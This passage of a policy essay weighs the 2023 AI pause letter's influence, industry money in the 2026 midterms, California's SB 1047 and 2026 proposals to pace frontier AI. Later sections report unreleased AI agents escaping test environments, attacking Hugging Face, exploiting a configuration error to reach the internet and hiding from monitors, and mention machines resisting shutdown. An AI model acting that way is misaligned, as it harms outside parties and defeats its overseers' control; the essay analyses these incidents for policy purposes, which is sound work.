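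The other critics have financial interests too. Andreessen and Sacks made their fortunes investing in technology start-ups, which do better with cheap open-weight models and few rules. LeCun attacked limits on open-weight models while he worked for Meta, which published such models, and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Ng's businesses build applications on other companies' models. Dismissing everyone with money at stake would leave hardly anyone in this debate except academics, many of whom are worried about the risks.

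By Alexander's test of timing, the critics also seem to be as sincere as Amodei. In 2015, long before anyone proposed a law that could have hurt his businesses, Ng compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. LeCun has kept the same view through a change of employer.

### The rival election funds

In the 2026 midterm elections, people from the AI industry paid for two opposing campaigns through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal rules to replace the differing state rules. Public First started months later to oppose it and supports stricter regulation.

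| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Brockman and his wife, $25 million together; Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025 | Amodei, $1 million; other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
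| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports the donations to Leading the Future, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports Amodei's. NDTV Profit gives the spending and results, though Public First supplied its own total. Campaign filings up to 20 October showed about $34 million and $39 million in direct spending on candidates, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Those filings end two weeks before the election and omit other kinds of spending, which may explain part of the gap.

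Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat by 35% to 39%, even though the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much. The success rates in the table are also a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future often supported candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear to obtain regulation. While OpenAI's chief executive was warning about extinction, its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the defeat of a man who had written a safety law. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, so the company itself was divided over his politics.

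Public First fits the charge of regulatory capture better, because a leading laboratory and its chief executive were supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. But it fits sincere concern equally well, and the size of the donations doesn't show which motive was behind them. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that the money was not spent on elections. That condition may have little effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free its remaining money for campaigns.

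Both networks are hard for outsiders to follow. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). HR NEWS notes that the safety side also has a transparency problem. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals on both sides, and complains that this money drowns out ordinary voters whichever network wins.

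### When does a motive matter?

Even if every charge were true, AI could still be dangerous. The Baptists' allies sold illegal whiskey, but that doesn't affect whether alcohol damages the liver. A person's motive for issuing a warning affects only how much the warning itself counts as evidence of danger.

If you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that everyone would warn about it if it were, the effect of a warning depends on how often the speaker would give one when there is no serious danger. If a disinterested expert would do so by mistake 20% of the time, the expert's warning should raise your estimate to about 36%. If an executive who profits from fear would do so 80% of the time, the executive's warning should raise it only to about 12%. If the executive would warn no matter what, your estimate should stay at 10%. None of these warnings is a reason to think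 AI is safe, although Eisman seems to conclude from them that it is. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance from someone who sells chips.

Motives matter most when outsiders cannot check a claim. Anyone can examine Russell's argument about why a machine might resist being switched off, so it makes no difference who pays him. But when Anthropic says that its models are speeding up its own research, or that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, the public has to rely largely on the company's word. A company that wants people to believe such claims can let independent researchers publish the evidence, including the embarrassing parts.

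Motives also matter when a company asks to be trusted with power. Karpf expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient, because each believes his own company has to win. He thinks sincerity makes this worse, since a person who is sure he is saving humanity can justify almost anything. This is a good reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary ones. But Karpf goes too far when he says Rationalists do not want government to intervene. People close to the movement have spent tens of millions of dollars electing candidates who promise government intervention.

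## Did the letter change AI policy?

No laboratory paused because of the letter. Two months after its release, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) said that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had become more intense.

Altman told an MIT audience in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he said this while criticizing the letter. At the same event he predicted that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, pointed to cost as a likely reason, since OpenAI had reportedly spent $100 million on training GPT-4. The name "GPT-5" is also a poor guide to OpenAI's work, because the company had already released several models stronger than GPT-4 by the time it announced one with that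 name in August 2025.

Other companies were speeding up. Amazon introduced its Titan language models within three weeks of the letter. Musk, its most famous signatory, had reportedly incorporated an AI company and bought thousands of chips to train a model of his own. Neither effort would have broken the letter's terms unless it involved training a system more powerful than GPT-4, but both companies were joining the race that the letter was meant to slow.

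The letter could still have changed what governments did, and its organisers soon began to judge it by that standard.

### Tegmark's assessment

In September 2023, when the six months were up, Max Tegmark considered the letter a success. He had not expected the companies to stop, and told Semafor that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether AI development should slow down, because many feared looking like "Luddite scaremongers" (Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He told The Guardian that the letter had more impact than he expected, and gave the US Senate hearings and the coming British summit as examples.

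He had described the goal in much the same way in April, less than three weeks after the letter came out, when he told reporters that a key aim was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation" (China Daily (2023)). This is some evidence against the view that he changed the goal after missing it, though it was already fairly clear by then that the laboratories would not stop. The letter itself calls for a pause and, failing that, a government moratorium. Starting a conversation is a much easier goal to meet, partly because nobody can say how much conversation there would have been without the letter.

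Tegmark still wanted to slow development. He wanted governments to set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs, and expected a pause to follow, since companies would have to wait until their models met the standards.

Other signatories disagreed about how much had changed. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Stuart Russell compared governments before the letter to an office that answers a warning of alien invasion with an automatic out-of-office reply. He said they had since come back and read the email. Gary Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

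The institute's staff wrote in the same statement that "since then" the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. All of that happened after the letter, but also after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### The European Parliament

The best evidence that the letter influenced lawmakers is *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published on 17 April 2023. They belonged to five political groups and included the two members leading Parliament's work on the bill. They cited the pause letter, shared some of its concerns and agreed with its "core message", but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements".

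They read that core message as a call for "significant political attention" to AI. (Some press reports, including China Daily's, said they asked for political "action", which is stronger.) Their reading was generous, since the letter's main request was for a pause, which the members did not endorse. Instead, they promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies adapt to many tasks. They also asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on AI.

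However, before mentioning the letter, the members wrote that the public's new access to powerful AI and a year of rapid improvement had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that another group of AI experts had just urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI in the Act. These experts worried that the rules would be worthless if they left out tools like ChatGPT, which aren't designed for high-risk uses but can easily be adapted to them.

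EU governments had put general-purpose AI into their version of the bill in December 2022, nearly four months before the letter, so the idea cannot have come from the letter. But the letter may have made Parliament more determined to write strict rules for the largest models. Meyer called the members' appeal "partly inspired" by the letter, which seems about right.

### The Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said the public had been fascinated by such tools for several months. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier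 because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Neither senator mentioned the pause letter in his opening statement. Their remarks suggest that ChatGPT, rather than the letter, prompted the hearing.

The letter's supporters were represented at the hearing. Marcus had signed the letter, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* noted, and the institute submitted a memorandum. But a submission is weak evidence of influence. The institute's memorandum takes up three pages of the printed record, while a report from another group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200.

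Signatories were more prominent at a second hearing in July, where Bengio and Russell testified alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). The letter may have helped Bengio and Russell get invitations, but they were also two of the best-known AI researchers in the world, so the senators might well have invited them anyway.

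Senators were more interested in regulating AI than in pausing it. Cory Booker said in May that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". But he supported a new federal agency for AI, as did Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The institute had recommended national AI agencies a month earlier.

Altman's proposal for a licensing agency also included independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself onto other computers. He said the easiest approach would be a compute threshold, which would require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. But he would have preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

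Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and told the senators that they didn't "have to slam the brakes on innovation" (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*). Her argument reappeared in official reasoning in California a year later.

### From voluntary promises to Bletchley Park

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased parameters from theft, and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. They did not agree to any limit on training. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that made part of this mandatory by requiring developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Neither the commitments nor the order mentions the pause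 letter.

The order fell far short of what the letter had asked for. If GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a new model could use almost five times as much computation before its developer had to report anything. At fivefold annual growth, that is about a year of progress. The order would probably not even have applied to the next model after GPT-4, which the letter would have stopped. Developers above the threshold only had to report the training run and did not need permission to proceed.

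The order did apply a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its drafters evidently thought smaller models could be dangerous too.

Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, ministers and executives met at Bletchley Park for the British government's AI Safety Summit. A group of members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit in April, though they wanted Biden and von der Leyen to call it. Tegmark counted the British summit among the letter's effects. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter, chaired the British government's new taskforce on advanced AI. The 28 countries at Bletchley and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that they would work together on the risks. Their declaration did not mention the letter or include an agreement to slow AI development.

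### Policymaking in the Pause

The Future of Life Institute published seven policy recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause* on 12 April 2023, so later policy can be compared with them in some detail. It meant governments to act on them whether or not the laboratories paused. The institute conceded that governments might not manage all of this within six months, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still".

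Several of the recommendations are stricter than their titles suggest. The one on computing power would require a company to complete a full risk assessment before getting access to a large number of specialised chips. Sellers of chips and cloud computing would have to verify their customers' identities, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. The recommendation on liability would make developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. The institute also wanted at least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory to go to technical safety research. It cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, in a year when private investment in AI came to nearly $100 billion.

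| Recommendation | Nearest step by the end of 2023 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and certification before release | Companies promised to allow outside testing | A certificate that an auditor could refuse |
| Conditions on access to computing power | American reporting duty above 10²⁶ operations | Any condition a developer had to meet first |
| National AI agencies | AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Power to enforce anything |
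| Liability for harm | No new federal law | Everything |
| Measures against leaked models | Companies promised to guard unreleased parameters | Compulsory watermarks inside models |
| Public money for safety research | £100 million for the British taskforce, not all of it for safety | A fixed share for safety |
| Standards for AI-generated content | Companies promised watermarks, and Biden ordered federal guidance | A binding federal rule on disclosure |

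Governments took up most of the subjects on the list, usually in a much weaker form. They may not have got the ideas from the institute, whose own staff wrote that the recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts". If so, officials could have heard about audits, agencies and compute monitoring from many other experts.

Adoption of a more unusual proposal would be better evidence of the letter's influence, because lawmakers would be less likely to have thought of it independently. The list has a few, including the alerts built into chips, the one-quarter share for safety research, and a duty for AI systems to put the user's interests ahead of the developer's. None of these became law in 2023.

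### Which cause did the work?

The letter was one of several events that could have moved governments in 2023, and they came close together.

| Date | Possible cause | Policy step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | | EU governments add general-purpose AI to their draft of the AI Act |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 29 March | The pause letter | |
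| 17 April | | Members of the European Parliament promise rules for foundation models |
| 1 May | Hinton announces that he has left Google and warns about AI | |
| 16 May | | First Senate hearing |
| 30 May | The Statement on AI Risk | |
| 7 June | | Britain announces its summit |
| 21 July | | Voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | | Biden's executive order |

The dates rule out a few explanations. Hinton's resignation came too late to explain what the members of the European Parliament wrote in April, and the Statement on AI Risk came too late to explain the first Senate hearing. The British announcement came eight days after the Statement, which makes the Statement a more plausible trigger than the March letter, although a government may take longer than eight days to plan a summit. By October, all five possible causes had happened, and their order does not show their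 relative importance.

The causes also affected each other. Without ChatGPT, few people outside the field would have read an open letter about language models. The letter in turn may have made it easier for Hinton to speak out and for executives to sign the Statement in May, as Tegmark's account implies. If so, the letter deserves part of the credit for what they achieved. But Hinton's age, his research and the abilities of GPT-4 could also explain his decision to speak out. The obvious way to find out is to ask him and the others involved.

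The best evidence would be the dated drafts, emails and calendars that the staff who drafted the executive order and Parliament's amendments must have kept. If the clauses on foundation models were already in a parliamentary draft from early March, the letter did not produce them. If officials started work in the first week of April and circulated the letter as their reason, there would be a strong case that it influenced policy. Interviews would be less reliable, since officials may not remember which of several news events first worried them, and few would want to say they had acted because of a petition.

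Daily counts of how often legislators mentioned AI could also help. A jump in late March, with little change after GPT-4's release two weeks earlier, would suggest that the letter rather than GPT-4 caused it. But people were still finding out what GPT-4 could do during those two weeks, so its effect would be hard to separate from the letter's. Comparing countries would not solve this, because newspapers probably covered the letter more where people were already worried about AI.

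On the evidence so far, ChatGPT looks like the main cause of the policy changes. The senators and members of the European Parliament who explained their reasons pointed first to the products the public was using. The letter probably directed some of their attention towards the largest models and the danger of losing control of them, and it may have brought forward decisions that governments would have made anyway. It's hard to find a measure that clearly wouldn't exist without it.

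### The case for openness

The organised reaction began before the Bletchley summit opened. On 31 October 2023, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement whose signatories, including Ng and LeCun, argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine the models. They accepted that open models carry risks but feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power in a few companies.

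Tegmark held the opposite view. He had told The Guardian in September that "dangerous technology should not be open source", whether it was a bioweapon or software. Both sides said they wanted safety and disliked concentrated power, but they disagreed about whether publishing a model helps people looking for its flaws more than people seeking to exploit them.

### SB 1047

The largest fight was over California's SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, and to modified versions if the changes cost at least $10 million (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). It was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

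Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed a way to turn off their models if something went wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), liability and the shutdown requirement would have covered only models that a developer directly controls. Developers of open-weight models would therefore not have had to switch off copies on other people's computers.

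The bill would also have put duties on companies that provide computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models. These measures and its liability provisions brought it closer to the recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause* than anything the federal government did, but it would not have paused any training.

The State Assembly passed the bill in late August 2024 by 49 votes to 15. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, criticized it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and explained why in a letter to the State Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

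| Objection | Newsom's position |
|---|---|
| Governments should regulate uses of AI, not models | Agreed. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting or handles sensitive data |
| Strict rules hold back innovation | Agreed, and noted that California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies |
| Size is a poor measure of danger | Agreed. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so |
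| The danger is speculative | Partly agreed. He wanted rules based on evidence, but said California could not wait for a major catastrophe |
| Only the federal government should act | Disagreed. He thought a California-only approach might be justified |
| Safety laws protect large companies from rivals | Did not raise it |

LeCun and Montgomery had both made the first of these objections in 2023. Newsom added that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A large model used to write shopping lists would have needed the same safety plan as one used to help run a power station.

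But customers may use the same model in different ways, and its developer cannot know all of them in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the alternative is to let companies develop such systems unsafely and then tell people what they may not do with them, with no way to enforce it. His argument is strong for catastrophic misuse, since somebody planning a cyberattack will ignore the terms of use. It is weaker for hiring or medical diagnosis, where rules about use can work well because employers and hospitals have to obey regulators.

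Some evidence supports Newsom's point about small models. The drug-design system that researchers repurposed for chemical weapons would have fallen far below both of the bill's thresholds. Biden's order had addressed this problem, at least for biology, by setting a separate, lower threshold. Newsom could have asked the legislature for something similar, but that would have made the bill stricter for universities and start-ups, and his other main complaint was that the bill endangered innovation. He thus criticized the bill both for covering too few models and for burdening the ones it covered.

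Newsom treated the risk more seriously than Ng or Andreessen did. To those who said there was no problem to solve, he answered, "I disagree." But he never mentioned human extinction, and the threats he named were ones such as deepfakes, disruption at work and attacks on critical infrastructure. He also contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed, which dealt with "specific, known risks". His preference for addressing known risks is close to the distraction argument, but he did not claim that SB 1047 had taken time away from the other bills, all of which the legislature had passed.

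The overlap between the veto message and the companies' objections does not prove that the companies persuaded him. He may have reached the same conclusions himself, or found their objections convenient. The same standard should apply here as to the pause letter, where a shared idea was not enough to prove influence.

### Washington reverses course

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the federal reporting requirement after less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

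In February, Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris at a successor to the Bletchley summit. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may be for the company's own benefit. Andreessen, Ng and LeCun had made the same charge of regulatory capture in 2023. Newsom had left it out of his veto message, but it was now part of the American government's public case against regulation.

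Newsom used industry objections to reject one method of protecting California from catastrophe, but he agreed that the state needed protection and signed a milder law a year later. Vance used them to question whether governments should be concentrating on safety at all.

### The law in December 2026

By the end of 2026, several laws had placed duties on developers of the largest AI models, though the United States had no general federal AI law.

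| Law | Status | Catastrophic risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and power to fine their developers since August 2026 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Bans on practices such as social scoring already apply, but most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring do not yet |
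| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Mostly left to other state laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Mostly left to other state laws |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | In force since January 2026 | None | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants |

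Compute thresholds remained in use after Biden's order ended. California kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, about half the estimated figure for GPT-4. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but below California's threshold.

These laws mostly require developers to plan, test and report. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules, but neither the EU nor California requires a company to get permission before starting a training run, however large.

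## Do the objections hold against later calls to slow down?

None of these laws sets a pace for training, the subject of three appeals made after the 2023 letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the industry had to slow down.

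Some of the 2023 objections hold up better than others against later calls to slow down. Unreleased AI agents broke out of test environments, which weakens the case for regulating only products. The objection about China still holds, and most of the answers to the enforcement objection have been proposed but not put into practice.

### Three appeals and their terms

The October 2025 statement is the strictest. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, a bipartisan coalition of more than 50,000 people signed it.

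The ban would not cover existing products or any training run that could not produce a superintelligence. But because a new model's abilities are hard to predict, an enforcer would have to stop runs well before they could produce one. That requires a limit on computation or abilities, and the statement does not set one.

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that leads to their successors. They wrote that the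 world currently lacks such tools (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The July letter's signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, described the request as preparation for future coordination. Like the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, the letter therefore committed nobody to anything, but it did make a specific request to a particular government, which the 2023 statement did not.

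Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

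On 30 November he turned these steps into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under these principles, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable new model would not be allowed to help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model whose abilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

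| | Pause letter, 2023 | Statement, October 2025 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The Future of Life Institute, with researchers and some executives | The same institute, with a bipartisan list of signatories | Employees of AI companies, including some of their leaders | The head of Anthropic |
| What would slow | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence, which would stop | Nothing yet; later, automated AI development | Gains in frontier models' abilities, and the use of new models to build their successors |
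| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold | Not stated | No fixed period overall; 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next |
| Condition for going on | Confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable | Scientific agreement on safety, and public support | None; the tools come first | Safety measures that keep up with abilities |
| How others would check | "Public and verifiable", without a method | No method | Finding a method is part of the request | Embedded evaluators, and tests by an agency or licensed outsiders |

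Amodei preferred thresholds based on what a model can do over caps on computing power, but he didn't propose specific levels. Mitchell complained in 2023 that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and the same complaint applies to Amodei's thresholds until an agency sets them.

### Why did company leaders change their minds?

Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

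That is a reasonable argument about technical research, but the drafters of the 2023 letter also wanted time for audits, safety protocols and tracking large pools of computing power. None of this required a capable model to experiment on. Three years later, Amodei and the other signatories told the American government that the tools for pacing AI development did not exist. If governments had started building them in 2023, the signatories might have had much less to ask for in the July letter.

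He wrote that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not explain how he arrived at those dates, but anyone can check the forecast by September 2027.

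The order of events suggests that the first reason mattered before the second existed. In January 2026, Amodei thought that slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also complained that some people had called for "extreme actions" in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company's Anthropic Institute had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause by June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

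Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked both it and OpenAI in the week before Amodei's first essay. Alberto credits Coxon's post and resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei did not list the resignation among his reasons. It may have affected when he published, but he had signed the employees' letter six weeks earlier, so it cannot explain the whole change.

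Sam Altman backed Amodei the same day, saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). OpenAI had already paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

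Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support, but Musk meant something weaker. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. A company could do that without slowing its training. Musk had asked for more in 2023, when he signed the pause letter.

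The leaders' view of competition has hardly changed. In 2023, Pichai asked what good it would do for one company to stop if the others continued, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as facing the same problem. Several of those leaders now want someone to change the rules for all the companies.

### Who said no?

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. This assumes the winner will be able to control what it has built, which is the point in dispute. Vice President Vance had already suggested in Paris in 2025 that established companies may want safety rules for their own benefit.

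Vance's suspicion fits Anthropic better in 2026 than it did when he spoke. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect the leading companies from newcomers who cannot afford to comply. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, which would spare most start-ups, but a start-up that caught up with the leaders would have to comply in full just as it became a serious rival.

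Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained instead that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An agency that can block a model could indeed use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Published thresholds and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, which is another reason the missing values matter.

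Jensen Huang, who also questioned the companies' motives, thought existing law and good engineering were enough. Mark Zuckerberg likewise preferred competition and legal liability to a coordinated slowdown. Competition works best when the people harmed by a bad product are its customers, who can buy from someone else. Hugging Face was attacked by agents it had never bought or used, so it could not take its business elsewhere. It could sue, and liability may well deter attacks of that size, though not catastrophes.

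Other critics thought Amodei's proposals were too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence permanently, wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, slowing the process would only delay the same outcome.

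### Research, tests and products

In 2023, LeCun argued for regulating products but not research. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for that position because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI could not have prevented the attack by withdrawing a product. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, and in September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

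Harm can therefore reach outsiders before release, and a regulator who waits for a product will sometimes act too late. This part of the 2023 case is now much weaker. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

But the incidents do not show that model capabilities must advance more slowly. They came from weak isolation, and a critic could call for strict testing rules without slowing research. OpenAI's repairs give that position some support. The company used teams of agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

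The same exercise also supports Amodei. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Each new model will probably be better at this, so repairs that secure a test environment against a company's current models may not hold against later ones. The faster new models arrive, the sooner those repairs may fail, which is a reason to care about the pace of development as well as isolation.

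### Who would check, and with what power?

Gates and Prabhakar doubted in 2023 that anyone could make AI companies stop. The US government has since shown that it can hold back a release. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But these actions restricted access to finished models, and training runs are harder to detect.

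A voluntary agreement among the companies also faces a legal obstacle that received little attention in 2023. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as a bare promise by competitors to limit output, as illegal without looking at their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight warns that a court could put a pacing agreement in the first group, in which case a good safety reason would probably not save it.

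The antitrust risk of an agreement would depend on its wording and structure. Competitors who promise to slow down together face much greater risk than competitors who jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

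The 2023 letter first called for a voluntary pause, which might therefore have been unlawful. Its fallback, government action, would have avoided the problem. Pichai was right that governments would have to be involved. Amodei's November proposal relies on a statute, which would bind each company without any agreement between them. It would also leave companies open to civil lawsuits, contrary to what Huang suspected.

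In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) found a weakness in the first step. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can do little more than report a broken promise. Amodei seems to have accepted the point by November, when he wrote that compliance should be compulsory, as in aviation.

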